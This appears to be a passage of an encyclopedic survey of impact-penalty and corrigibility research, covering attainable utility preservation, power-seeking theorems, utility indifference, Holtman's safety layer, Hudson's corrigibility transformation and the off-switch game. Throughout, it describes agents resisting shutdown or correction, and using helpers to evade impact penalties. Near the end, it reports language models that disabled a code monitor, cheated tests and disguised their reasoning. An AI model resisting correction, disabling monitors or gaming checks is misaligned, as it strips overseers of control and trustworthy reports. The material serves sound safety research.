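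This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper took orders, the robot could achieve the red goal in one move by ordering it to press the red button, so the robot's attainable utility would rise. The helper also has to avoid pressing the button unprompted, because the robot could then achieve the goal just by waiting. The penalty was supposed to stop the robot from being able to press the button, but now it only stops the helper from pressing it.

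Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the robot has to give the helper its legs, it can no longer reach the red button and receives the penalty. The robot would avoid the penalty if the helper obeyed its orders, but then it would have kept its options. Armstrong's results for each kind of penalty are as follows.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise default | Inaction default |
|---|---|---|
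| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Not evaded |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Mostly evaded |
| Changes to listed features of the world | Evaded | Not evaded |

The last row covers measures such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of air pressures and stock prices, which do not depend on who caused a change. Naiff and Goel add that a penalty for losses can be unsafe even if it is hard to evade, because a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically and still keep every option it had.

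The problem can arise without a helper, because a penalty based on what the agent could do in future gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could pass the red button without penalty. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

Armstrong designed these worlds by hand and assumed agents that plan perfectly. With many auxiliary goals, a helper would have to keep the agent's attainable utility steady for all of them at once. Armstrong expects a capable helper could manage this, and notes that it would only need to reduce the total penalty.

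### Turner's variant

In a reply to *Appendix*, Turner called this problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Turner then proposed a variant with the agent's primary reward as its only auxiliary goal. A helper can hold the agent's ability to reach a red button steady while the agent becomes much better at its real task. If the penalty measures ability at the real task, the agent can no longer improve one without the other. The penalty becomes

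$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\, 0\right)}{V^{*}_R(s) - Q^{*}_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s_a$ is the next state if the agent acts and $s_\varnothing$ the next state if it does nothing.

The numerator is the increase in what the agent could achieve from the next step on. It leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect reward without penalty as long as it does not become better able to collect reward later. The denominator is the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step. When shutdown is still some way off, that loss is small, so the numerator and denominator are both small and the penalty does not fade. In the Correction gridworld, this agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original one-step version needed a λ above 1 to leave the switch alone.

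Critics on the forum objected that the variant abandons the penalty's original purpose. A primary reward that does not mention vases gives the agent no reason to protect them, whereas random goals did. The critics also doubted that any λ would make the agent cautious but still useful, rather than making it do nothing or simply maximize its reward.

The variant does not rule out helpers either. Armstrong suggested building a helper whose behavior depends on when the agent finishes it. A helper finished on time holds the agent back for one turn before starting work, while one finished a turn late starts immediately. Continuing to build and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward at each step, so there is no increase to penalize. Turner broadly agreed that an agent can undermine the method if it can restrict its own future actions, and he did not know of a design that removed the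 incentive.

### A formal definition of power

In the teleporter example, the penalty fails because the robot's measured power stays the same while the helper's real power grows. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined an agent's power in a state as its average attainable utility over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments:

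$$\mathrm{Power}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total of the later rewards into an average per step, since their discounted weights sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. In the room with two vases, when γ is close to 1, power equals the average that the random goals gave. It ranges from 0.83 with both vases intact down to 0.5 when the agent is off.

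Attainable utility preservation with random goals is closely related to this definition. If rewards depend only on the state and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the average unscaled penalty for an action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left|Q^{*}_R(s,a) - Q^{*}_R(s,\varnothing)\right| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Power}(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Power}(s_\varnothing)\right]\right|.$$

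Any action that changes the agent's power has a penalty, and with γ = 0.996 the average penalty is at least 248 times the change in power. An action can also have a penalty without changing the agent's power, because gains and losses that cancel out in power still add up in the penalty. The penalty is therefore stricter than a limit on changes in power, but like the definition, it covers only the agent's power, not the helper's.

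### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used the definition to study which actions are optimal across many reward functions. They take one reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to the states. In the room with two vases, five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Without discounting, the best plan is to end up in the state with the highest reward. That is the off state in 24 of the 120 cases, and in the other 96 the agent does better to keep running.

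The theorems generalize this count. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with the states relabelled. Under some further conditions, at least as many reassignments of any reward function favour the first action as the second. For agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, most reassignments make it optimal to avoid ending up in any particular state. An agent that enters the off state can never leave it, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids shutdown.

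The same reasoning suggests that optimal policies tend not to break a vase at the first opportunity, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. Keeping options open can therefore make an agent both careful with vases and resistant to shutdown.

"Most" here refers to a count of reassignments, not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to choose some reward functions than others. They also give an example of a world in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines the limits of arguments from such theorems.

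### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorems assume optimal agents that can observe everything relevant about their surroundings, but trained agents are rarely optimal, and most cannot observe that much. A trained agent's goal may also differ from the reward function it was trained on.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. The condition applies to any process that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Suppose there are $n$ ways of rearranging the settings, each of which turns any setting that leads to a choice from set $A$ into one that leads to a choice from set $B$, and no two of them produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

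A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man illustrates this. The player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If a setting leads to death, swapping death's value with the cherry's leads to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's leads to the apple. At least twice as many settings therefore lead to survival as to death.

The process does not have to maximize anything. A random choice among the three outcomes leads to survival two thirds of the time. A rule that chooses death only when a six-position dial is set to 1 leads to survival at the other five settings. The theorem does not apply to a process that always chooses death, because that process is not retargetable.

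Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many tasks. This part of their case is speculative. Their theorem counts possible settings, but developers choose theirs deliberately and can include examples of accepting shutdown. In his thesis, which includes both papers, Turner treats the theorems as grounds for expecting that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Whether a particular trained model does so has to be tested empirically.

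### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every penalty discussed so far needs a safe default. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it leads to a crash when an agent is driving on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise default is especially dangerous here, because it means comparing the agent's action at every step of the journey with letting go of the controls. Inaction from the start is no better if the agent takes over from a human driver in a car that is already moving.

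Suppose the agent could achieve ten equally valuable goals if it steers around a bend, but only one if it does nothing and crashes. Attainable utility preservation divides the nine extra goals by the one that would have remained, which gives steering a penalty of 9. This is larger than the penalty of 4 for disabling the off switch in the room with two vases. The formula treats the two actions alike because in each case the agent would have lost most of its abilities by doing nothing.

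A penalty only for lost options does not discourage steering, but it also fails to discourage lesser damage. If the agent scrapes a parked car while rounding the bend, it incurs no penalty because it still has far more options than it would have had after a crash.

A designer can choose a different default, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues think this is not always feasible, and that it is slow because it takes expert knowledge of each task. They say designers need to solve the problem before using these penalties in tasks that require continuous control.

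Rollouts have a similar weakness when the agent predicts an action's effects by assuming that it will do nothing afterwards. A robot that jumps, for example, has to assume that it won't prepare for the landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's actual policy for the prediction instead.

### Worlds in which every action looks large

A small action can have enormous consequences in a chaotic world. In Naiff and Goel's example, someone lifts a finger and slightly changes the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds. A genetically different person is born, and history takes a different course. Almost any other action would have a similarly large effect compared with not taking it.

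This makes λ very hard to choose. At most values the agent does nothing, because even walking across a room has a large penalty. If the designer lowers λ until the agent will walk, the penalty may no longer distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues point out that better predictions make this worse, because an agent that can trace more of its effects is penalized for more of them. Making the agent worse at prediction would also make it worse at avoiding harm.

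Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because chaotic effects such as changes in the weather show up even in a coarse description. The size of an effect can also be a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that predicts that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Under a measure of displaced mass, that shift would count as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

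Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of two specific futures. Suppose a robot's movements change which days it will rain next year, but the chance of rain on any given day is 30% whether or not the robot moves. Comparing two simulated years would show hundreds of differences, but comparing the probabilities would show none. Dropping a vase would still count, because it might raise the probability that the vase breaks from 1% to 100%. Armstrong and Levinstein's original measure already used probabilities, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on the idea. The approach also works only if the agent can't predict details like the weather. If it could forecast next year's weather exactly, its probabilities of rain would all be 0 or 1, and every changed day would count again.

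The agent makes these predictions with its own model of the world, which can change as it learns. Its measure of impact might then stop matching what people care about. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as a serious act. The agent would also have an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appeared to have little impact. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem.

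### Good effects and bad ones

Even a perfect measure of the size of an agent's effects does not distinguish harm from benefit. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste. Suppose two reactions produce the same amount of product, but one releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste and the other 30 kilograms of oxygen. The agent chooses the toxic reaction at every positive penalty weight λ for which the plant runs, because that reaction produces less waste. If the agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would discourage that too.

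Attainable utility preservation lets designers include values by choosing auxiliary goals that toxic waste would set back and oxygen would not. But they would have to anticipate which effects matter, and the penalty was supposed to make this unnecessary.

Naiff and Goel argue that people could still teach an agent about impact more easily than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, though not on whether it was good. When people disagree about the size of an effect, the agent could use the highest estimate, since an overestimate makes it less useful but does not directly cause harm. Naiff and Goel also suggest ruling out actions with high impact and low or uncertain value, such as restraining a person who the agent believes might commit a crime. They warn that an agent trained on human ratings of impact might learn to exploit mistakes in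 the ratings.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask its designer for guidance when a penalty is high. The plant's controller could describe both reactions and ask which waste is acceptable. This would avoid the toxic choice if the controller can identify the waste products and the designer knows which are dangerous.

### Lowering the weight

Designers usually choose λ by lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the last reduction could skip the useful values, and Lindner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any fixed step size.

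Suppose an agent has three plans. Doing nothing earns no reward and has no impact. A useful plan earns 0.6 with an impact of 1, and a harmful plan earns 1 with an impact of 2. If the penalty is λ times the impact, the useful plan scores $0.6 - \lambda$ and the harmful one $1 - 2\lambda$, so the agent chooses the useful plan only if λ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who starts with λ at 1.4 and keeps halving it will skip that range. The agent does nothing at 1.4 and 0.7, then carries out the harmful plan at 0.35.

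Smaller reductions in λ would solve the problem in this case, but not if the harmful plan had an impact of 1.5. The agent would then prefer the harmful plan to the useful one whenever λ was below 0.8, and would prefer doing nothing to the useful plan whenever λ was above 0.6, so no value of λ would make it choose the useful plan. Even with tiny reductions, it would switch directly from doing nothing to the harmful plan when λ fell below 0.67.

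A fixed limit on impact would work in that case, since any limit of at least 1 and below 1.5 allows the useful plan and rules out the harmful one. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can represent such a limit in mathematical optimization, but some limits, like those in this example, have no equivalent λ. A designer who sets a limit directly still has to choose the number, and raising it in overly large steps would carry the same danger.

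Turner responds to this danger by arguing that a good impact measure should give catastrophes a much higher impact than useful plans. Suppose no plan can earn more than 1, a useful plan earns 0.3 with an impact of 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The agent prefers the useful plan to doing nothing once λ is below 0.3. It cannot prefer a catastrophe to the useful plan until λ is below $0.7/9$, or about 0.078. A designer who starts above 0.3 and repeatedly halves λ will therefore see the agent choose the useful plan before λ is low enough for it to choose a catastrophe. This guarantee depends on the measured impact of catastrophes, so it fails if the agent can use a helper to cause one with a low penalty.

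The designer also has to recognize when to stop adjusting λ. Naiff and Goel warn that the safe range of λ may be unstable, and that an agent may know of long-term effects its designers cannot foresee. An agent that appears useful and harmless at one value of λ may already have begun something damaging. Overman and Bayati's 2026 method adjusts λ from observed losses instead of relying on the designer's judgement, but it too can respond only to harm that has been detected.

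## Objectives that accept being changed

In the Correction gridworld, attainable utility preservation outweighed the agent's reason to avoid shutdown but did not remove that reason. Other researchers try to remove it by looking for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by preventing a correction.

### Why an agent resists a new objective

Suppose a factory robot earns a reward of 1 for each widget, makes one widget per step, and has ten steps left. After the second step, its designers plan to replace this objective with one that rewards repairing machines. If the robot lets them, it will make two widgets. If it spends the first step locking them out, it will make nine. The robot compares these outcomes by its present objective, which gives no value to the eight steps of repair work it could do under the new one, however good that work is. It therefore locks the designers out.

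A penalty of more than 7 for locking the designers out would change the robot's choice. Soares and colleagues argue against relying on such penalties. The robot would still score higher if its objective stayed the same, so it would have a reason to search for methods the penalty does not cover, such as an unusual way of convincing the designers that they want widgets. They compare adding a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. In their view, it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to defeat its designers, even if the search is likely to fail.

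They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its objective is enough. An agent that has to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction might conclude that drugs do. It would then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

### Accepting a goal without being able to achieve it

An agent can accept a new goal that it has already made impossible to achieve. *Conservative Agency* describes a robot that broke a machine it later needed for its corrected objective.

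An agent can also keep other goals achievable but refuse to adopt them. In the room with two vases, it might leave both intact but block its owner's every attempt to change its objective. Work on corrigible objectives is mainly about preventing this resistance.

### Putting a value on shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a utility function, a numerical score for everything that happens, that meets five requirements:

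1. If people press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes the designers' normal utility function.

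In the model, the agent acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The designers supply a normal utility function $U_N$, which may be wrong, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ otherwise.

This works only if shutdown has the right value. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility for each choice is as follows.

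| Value of shutdown | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent gives up some value to prevent shutdown if shutdown is worth less to it than the work, and to bring shutdown about if it is worth more. When the two are worth exactly the same, the agent leaves the shutdown button alone. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* explains these results with casino gambles and points out that they follow from ordinary expected-value reasoning, with no special assumptions about AI.

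Soares and colleagues think an agent that values shutdown too highly could be very dangerous, because if it could not reach its own button, it might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, considers this problem less serious and proposes giving AI systems the goal of shutting down. Such a system would press its own button if it had access to it, and if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming people.

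### Utility indifference

Designers cannot give shutdown a fixed value, because the value of continuing to work changes. For example, an agent that won a lottery would suddenly have much more to lose by shutting down. Utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown automatically.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as betraying people successfully, it has no reason to seize the detonator first, because that would only complicate its plan.

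In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does. The correction $f$ depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1\right].$$

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, then $f$ is 7 and the agent expects 10 with or without a press.

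Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after someone presses the button and that it will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. Before a press, it acts exactly like an ordinary maximizer that believes nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad consequences.

The agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys stop commands would give it 9.9 units of normal utility, while software that ignores them would give it 10. If people press the button and the machinery keeps running, $U_S$ is −1,000. But the correction then rises to $10 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}010$, so the agent still ends up with 10 and chooses the software that ignores stop commands. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* describes an AI controlling a fleet of drones that would not give up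 even a little utility to make sure the drones could land safely after a shutdown.

The agent also has a reason to get the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In a more complex setting, it might take wild gambles and commit itself to destructive acts after every loss so that people would shut it down.

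Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for the method: the agent should preserve the switch, not prevent people from using it, and not cause them to use it. The 2015 construction fails to achieve the first aim and only partly achieves the other two. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference when it rewrote itself, but warned that this was not certain.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the expectations might stop the agent from building the arm. They considered the neglected shutdown mechanism harder to fix, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer before the button is pressed cannot also spend resources on remaining easy to stop. They concluded that the problem was wide open, and added that $U_S$ is hard to write. For example, an agent that shuts down halfway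 through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stops its machinery immediately.

### A safety layer that pays compensation

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, a 2020 revision of a 2019 paper, Holtman set out to solve these problems with a safety layer that designers could add to any utility maximizer. The main example is a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 and an electric car earns 1. After people press a button to stop petrol production, each new petrol car earns −2. They will press it after step 6 unless the agent lobbies for an earlier or later press. The agent can build one fewer car in each step it spends lobbying.

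The agent gains 10 by delaying the press one step and loses 2 for each step it spends lobbying. Without the safety layer, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever it had any influence, and with enough influence it avoided the press for the whole run.

The safety layer adds a balancing term to the agent's reward at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state just after the press, $V_N(x)$ is what the agent could have earned from there under the old reward, and $V_S(x)$ is what it can earn under the new one. With ten steps left and no discounting, the agent would have earned 200 from petrol cars and will earn 100 from electric cars, so it receives 100 in compensation. It ends up with 200 with or without a press, and lobbying only reduces the number of cars it builds. In the simulations with this term, the agent did not lobby at any level of influence. It built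 petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards.

The 2015 formula calculates its correction from the step before the press, so the agent gets credit for building the arm. Holtman simulated a similar gamble in which the agent builds either 20 cars or none, and an arm presses the button if the agent loses. Agents with corrections modelled on the 2015 formula gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. The agent with the new term gambled only when its chance was at least 50%, where the gamble is worth as much as building 10 cars.

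Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent acts exactly as it would with only the normal reward until the button is pressed, and exactly as it would with only the shutdown reward afterwards. This meets the first and fifth requirements. The second and third still depend on engineering, because a small advantage can lead an indifferent agent to interfere with the button. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if tampering with it lowered a step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if tampering raised production by 1%.

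Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For example, the agent could treat the button as pressed whenever it stops receiving signed permission messages from a remote centre. To keep its old objective, it would then have to steal or crack the signing key.

Indifference also makes the agent plan badly for corrections it can foresee. In one run, the agent spent step 6 expanding its petrol line, but the press came immediately afterwards and it never used the expansion.

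### What utility preservation protects

In Holtman's paper, utility preservation means that an agent protects its own utility function from change. This is different from attainable utility preservation, which tries to keep an agent able to achieve other goals. Protecting its utility function makes an ordinary maximizer resist correction, but here the same tendency protects the safety layer, because the response to the button, the shutdown reward and the balancing term are all parts of the function that the agent has a reason to keep.

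Holtman argues that the 2015 analysis missed this incentive partly because its model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In the newer model, the function is part of the world, so the agent can predict what would happen if something rewrote it.

Suppose the agent could rewrite its shutdown reward, and that doing so would reduce what it earns after a button press from 100 to 60, as measured by the original shutdown reward. The balancing term would still be $200 - 100 = 100$, because it is calculated for an agent that follows the original shutdown reward. The agent would receive $60 + 100 = 160$ instead of 200, so it does not rewrite the reward.

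The agent does not automatically protect the equipment it will need after the button is pressed. In one simulation, it would not give up a single car to save its ability to build electric cars, and it stood idle once that ability was gone. Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain what it needs for its shutdown behaviour, and a second term to meet it. This term subtracts 10,000 from the reward at any step before the press when $V_S(x)$ is below a threshold. Since $V_S$ is the attainable utility of the later objective, the term preserves an option. But the designer has to specify that objective in advance, whereas attainable utility preservation is meant for cases where nobody knows it yet.

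The second term also affects what the agent builds. With only the balancing term, the agent was indifferent between a second petrol line that would stop on command and an equally cheap one that would not. With both terms, it chose the line that would stop. If the line made only petrol engines, the agent would still have no preference, because the shutdown reward counts only complete cars. To meet the fourth requirement in such cases, Holtman relies on the assumption that capable agents will usually try to keep control of what they build.

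### Weasels, cats and self-sabotage

The proofs assume that the agent's surroundings are not hostile, so that it can always keep its reward function intact and doing so is always its best choice. Holtman gives two examples of how this can fail. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, which no design could survive. In the other, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. In the simulations, the agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press.

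An extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the cat's price to about 5,000 cars. With a penalty this large, a blackmailer could demand cars by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was not very credible, and the agent might spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites.

The first version of the proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains. Without this assumption, the agent can gain from what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that will wreck electric car production if it detects an agent with only the shutdown reward. The device never goes off, because the real agent has the combined reward, but it lowers $V_S$, which is calculated for an agent with only the shutdown reward. If $V_S$ falls from 100 to 40, the compensation rises from 100 to 160. The agent still earns 100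 from electric cars, so a press is now worth 260 instead of 200, and the agent lobbies to have the button pressed sooner.

Holtman's repair calculates $V_S$ for an agent that physically contains the combined reward but follows only the shutdown part. The device cannot distinguish this agent from the real one. The repaired version still assumes that the agent's sensors work, but the only other assumption it needs is that the reward function stays intact. Holtman also notes that a later paper describes an agent that meets all six requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want.

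### Paying the agent as if it had refused

In October 2025, Hudson introduced the corrigibility transformation, which modifies a given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The transformation lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, but rewards it for not refusing.

1. Every action $a$ comes in two versions. The agent takes the same action in both, but with $a_0$ it refuses any update that arrives, and with $a_1$ it accepts.
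2. For each action, a predictor estimates $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the value for the original goal $G$ if the agent refuses updates and keeps pursuing $G$.
3. The agent receives that value whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it chooses to accept.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent considers only its immediate reward and has no reason to preserve its goal for the sake of later rewards. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Tampering with the goal or the predictor would therefore come too late to raise that reward.

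Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a target. The direct route has a 50% chance of a shutdown request. A detour past a button that disables such requests reduces the reward by 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
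| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

With the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent takes the detour, which is worth 9 instead of 5. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts. It gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also gains nothing from an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because its reward is calculated as if it would refuse the shutdown. Hudson cautions that the agent may still block updates if it can do so without losing reward, so disrupting the channels should lose it at least a little reward.

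Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible as long as the goal does not reward its own preservation. Until the first update request, the agent's expected score on the original goal is as high as if it had pursued that goal directly. If no updates take effect, no other corrigible goal does better by that measure. The performance results assume that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. They also use exact action values, which a trained network can only approximate.

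The basic version gives the agent no reason to make its creations corrigible. An extended version first subtracts a large penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible, or that would create others that are not, and then applies the transformation. It also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so that creating corrigible ones does not put its original goal at a disadvantage. Hudson proves that the extended version passes corrigibility on without losing performance relative to a goal that already includes the penalty. The proof assumes a known list of the forbidden actions. Hudson leaves fully defining that list to later work, and suggests that for now it could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

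### Gridworlds and a code monitor

Hudson tested the transformation in a gridworld where the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request, one through an authorized channel and the other through an unauthorized one. The agent could disable each tile by pressing a separate button. The table gives the percentage of 64 training runs in which the trained agent showed each behavior.

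| Agent | Accepted authorized shutdown | Disabled the authorized tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary training | 6.3 | 10.9 | 87.5 |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9.4 | 10.9 | 85.9 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 | 62.5 | 48.4 |

The transformed agent accepted about as many shutdowns as the 90% chance allows, and the unauthorized tile never stopped it. The transformed agent reached the goal in every run when the authorized tile was off from the start. The agent that could not refuse often took the detour, as in the worked example.

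In a second gridworld, the agent picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 97.7% of test episodes, and the ordinarily trained agent did so in 5.1%. The agent that could not refuse learned to avoid the fruit that triggered updates, picking 0.33 pieces per episode, compared with 7.82 for the ordinarily trained agent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful (96.4%), but less well where it was scarce (74.4%, compared with 95.0% for the transformation).

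The third experiment tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. They were instructed to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning in 17.3% of the cases where they cheated. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, these figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%.

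This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results because Hudson did not train the models on the new goal. The prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The rate may therefore have fallen to 1.0% mainly because the models followed a direct instruction. They still cheated about as often as before, at 92.2%, which is consistent with a method that changes how an agent responds to correction but leaves the rest of its goal unchanged.

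### Objections, and who gets to make the change

A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's informal account of the method, objected that the agent has to learn what would happen if it refused updates. This could take many training steps while the agent is not yet corrigible, so the training seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model with a good understanding of the world would need far fewer steps, and that training any very capable AI outside a simulation raises the same difficulty.

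The reader also questioned whether trained models would reason about the consequences of their actions the way the method assumes, or pursue their reward at all. Hudson suggested explicitly training models to reason this way, but worried that this might not be robust. Hudson argued that if models do not pursue goals, they have less reason to resist correction, and the transformed reward would still reinforce accepting updates.

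The transformation applies only to authorized channels, so the agent can still have a reason to resist changes made any other way, or even to seize power to prevent them. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* argues that people could interrupt such an attempt through an authorized channel, though this requires them to notice in time. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or may block shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests combining the transformation with methods that make agents cautious, such as attainable utility preservation.

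Hudson also warns that whoever controls the authorized channels could redirect an agent from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. Somebody therefore has to decide which channels are authorized, who may use them and which changes they may make. Hudson suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. Holtman raises a related conflict over the stop button, since an agent that exploits a loophole may harm the public while making money for its owner. Emergency services might need the power to press the button without asking the owner.

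## Low impact as one part of a ranked objective

Hudson suggested combining a corrigible goal with attainable utility preservation. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University puts both into one objective. The objective ranks obedience above low impact and low impact above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for disobedience. Nayebi calls this approach the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot and a person who can turn it off.

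### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot with a plan has three choices. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan, for example by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can wait and let the human switch it off or allow the plan. The robot shares the human's goals but is uncertain how good the plan is.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the human knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off if it isn't, waiting is worth 6 on average, so the robot waits.

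This result depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6 - 10q$, and the robot does better by bypassing the human when $q$ is above 40%. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses another condition from the original paper, which is that the robot can't get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide.

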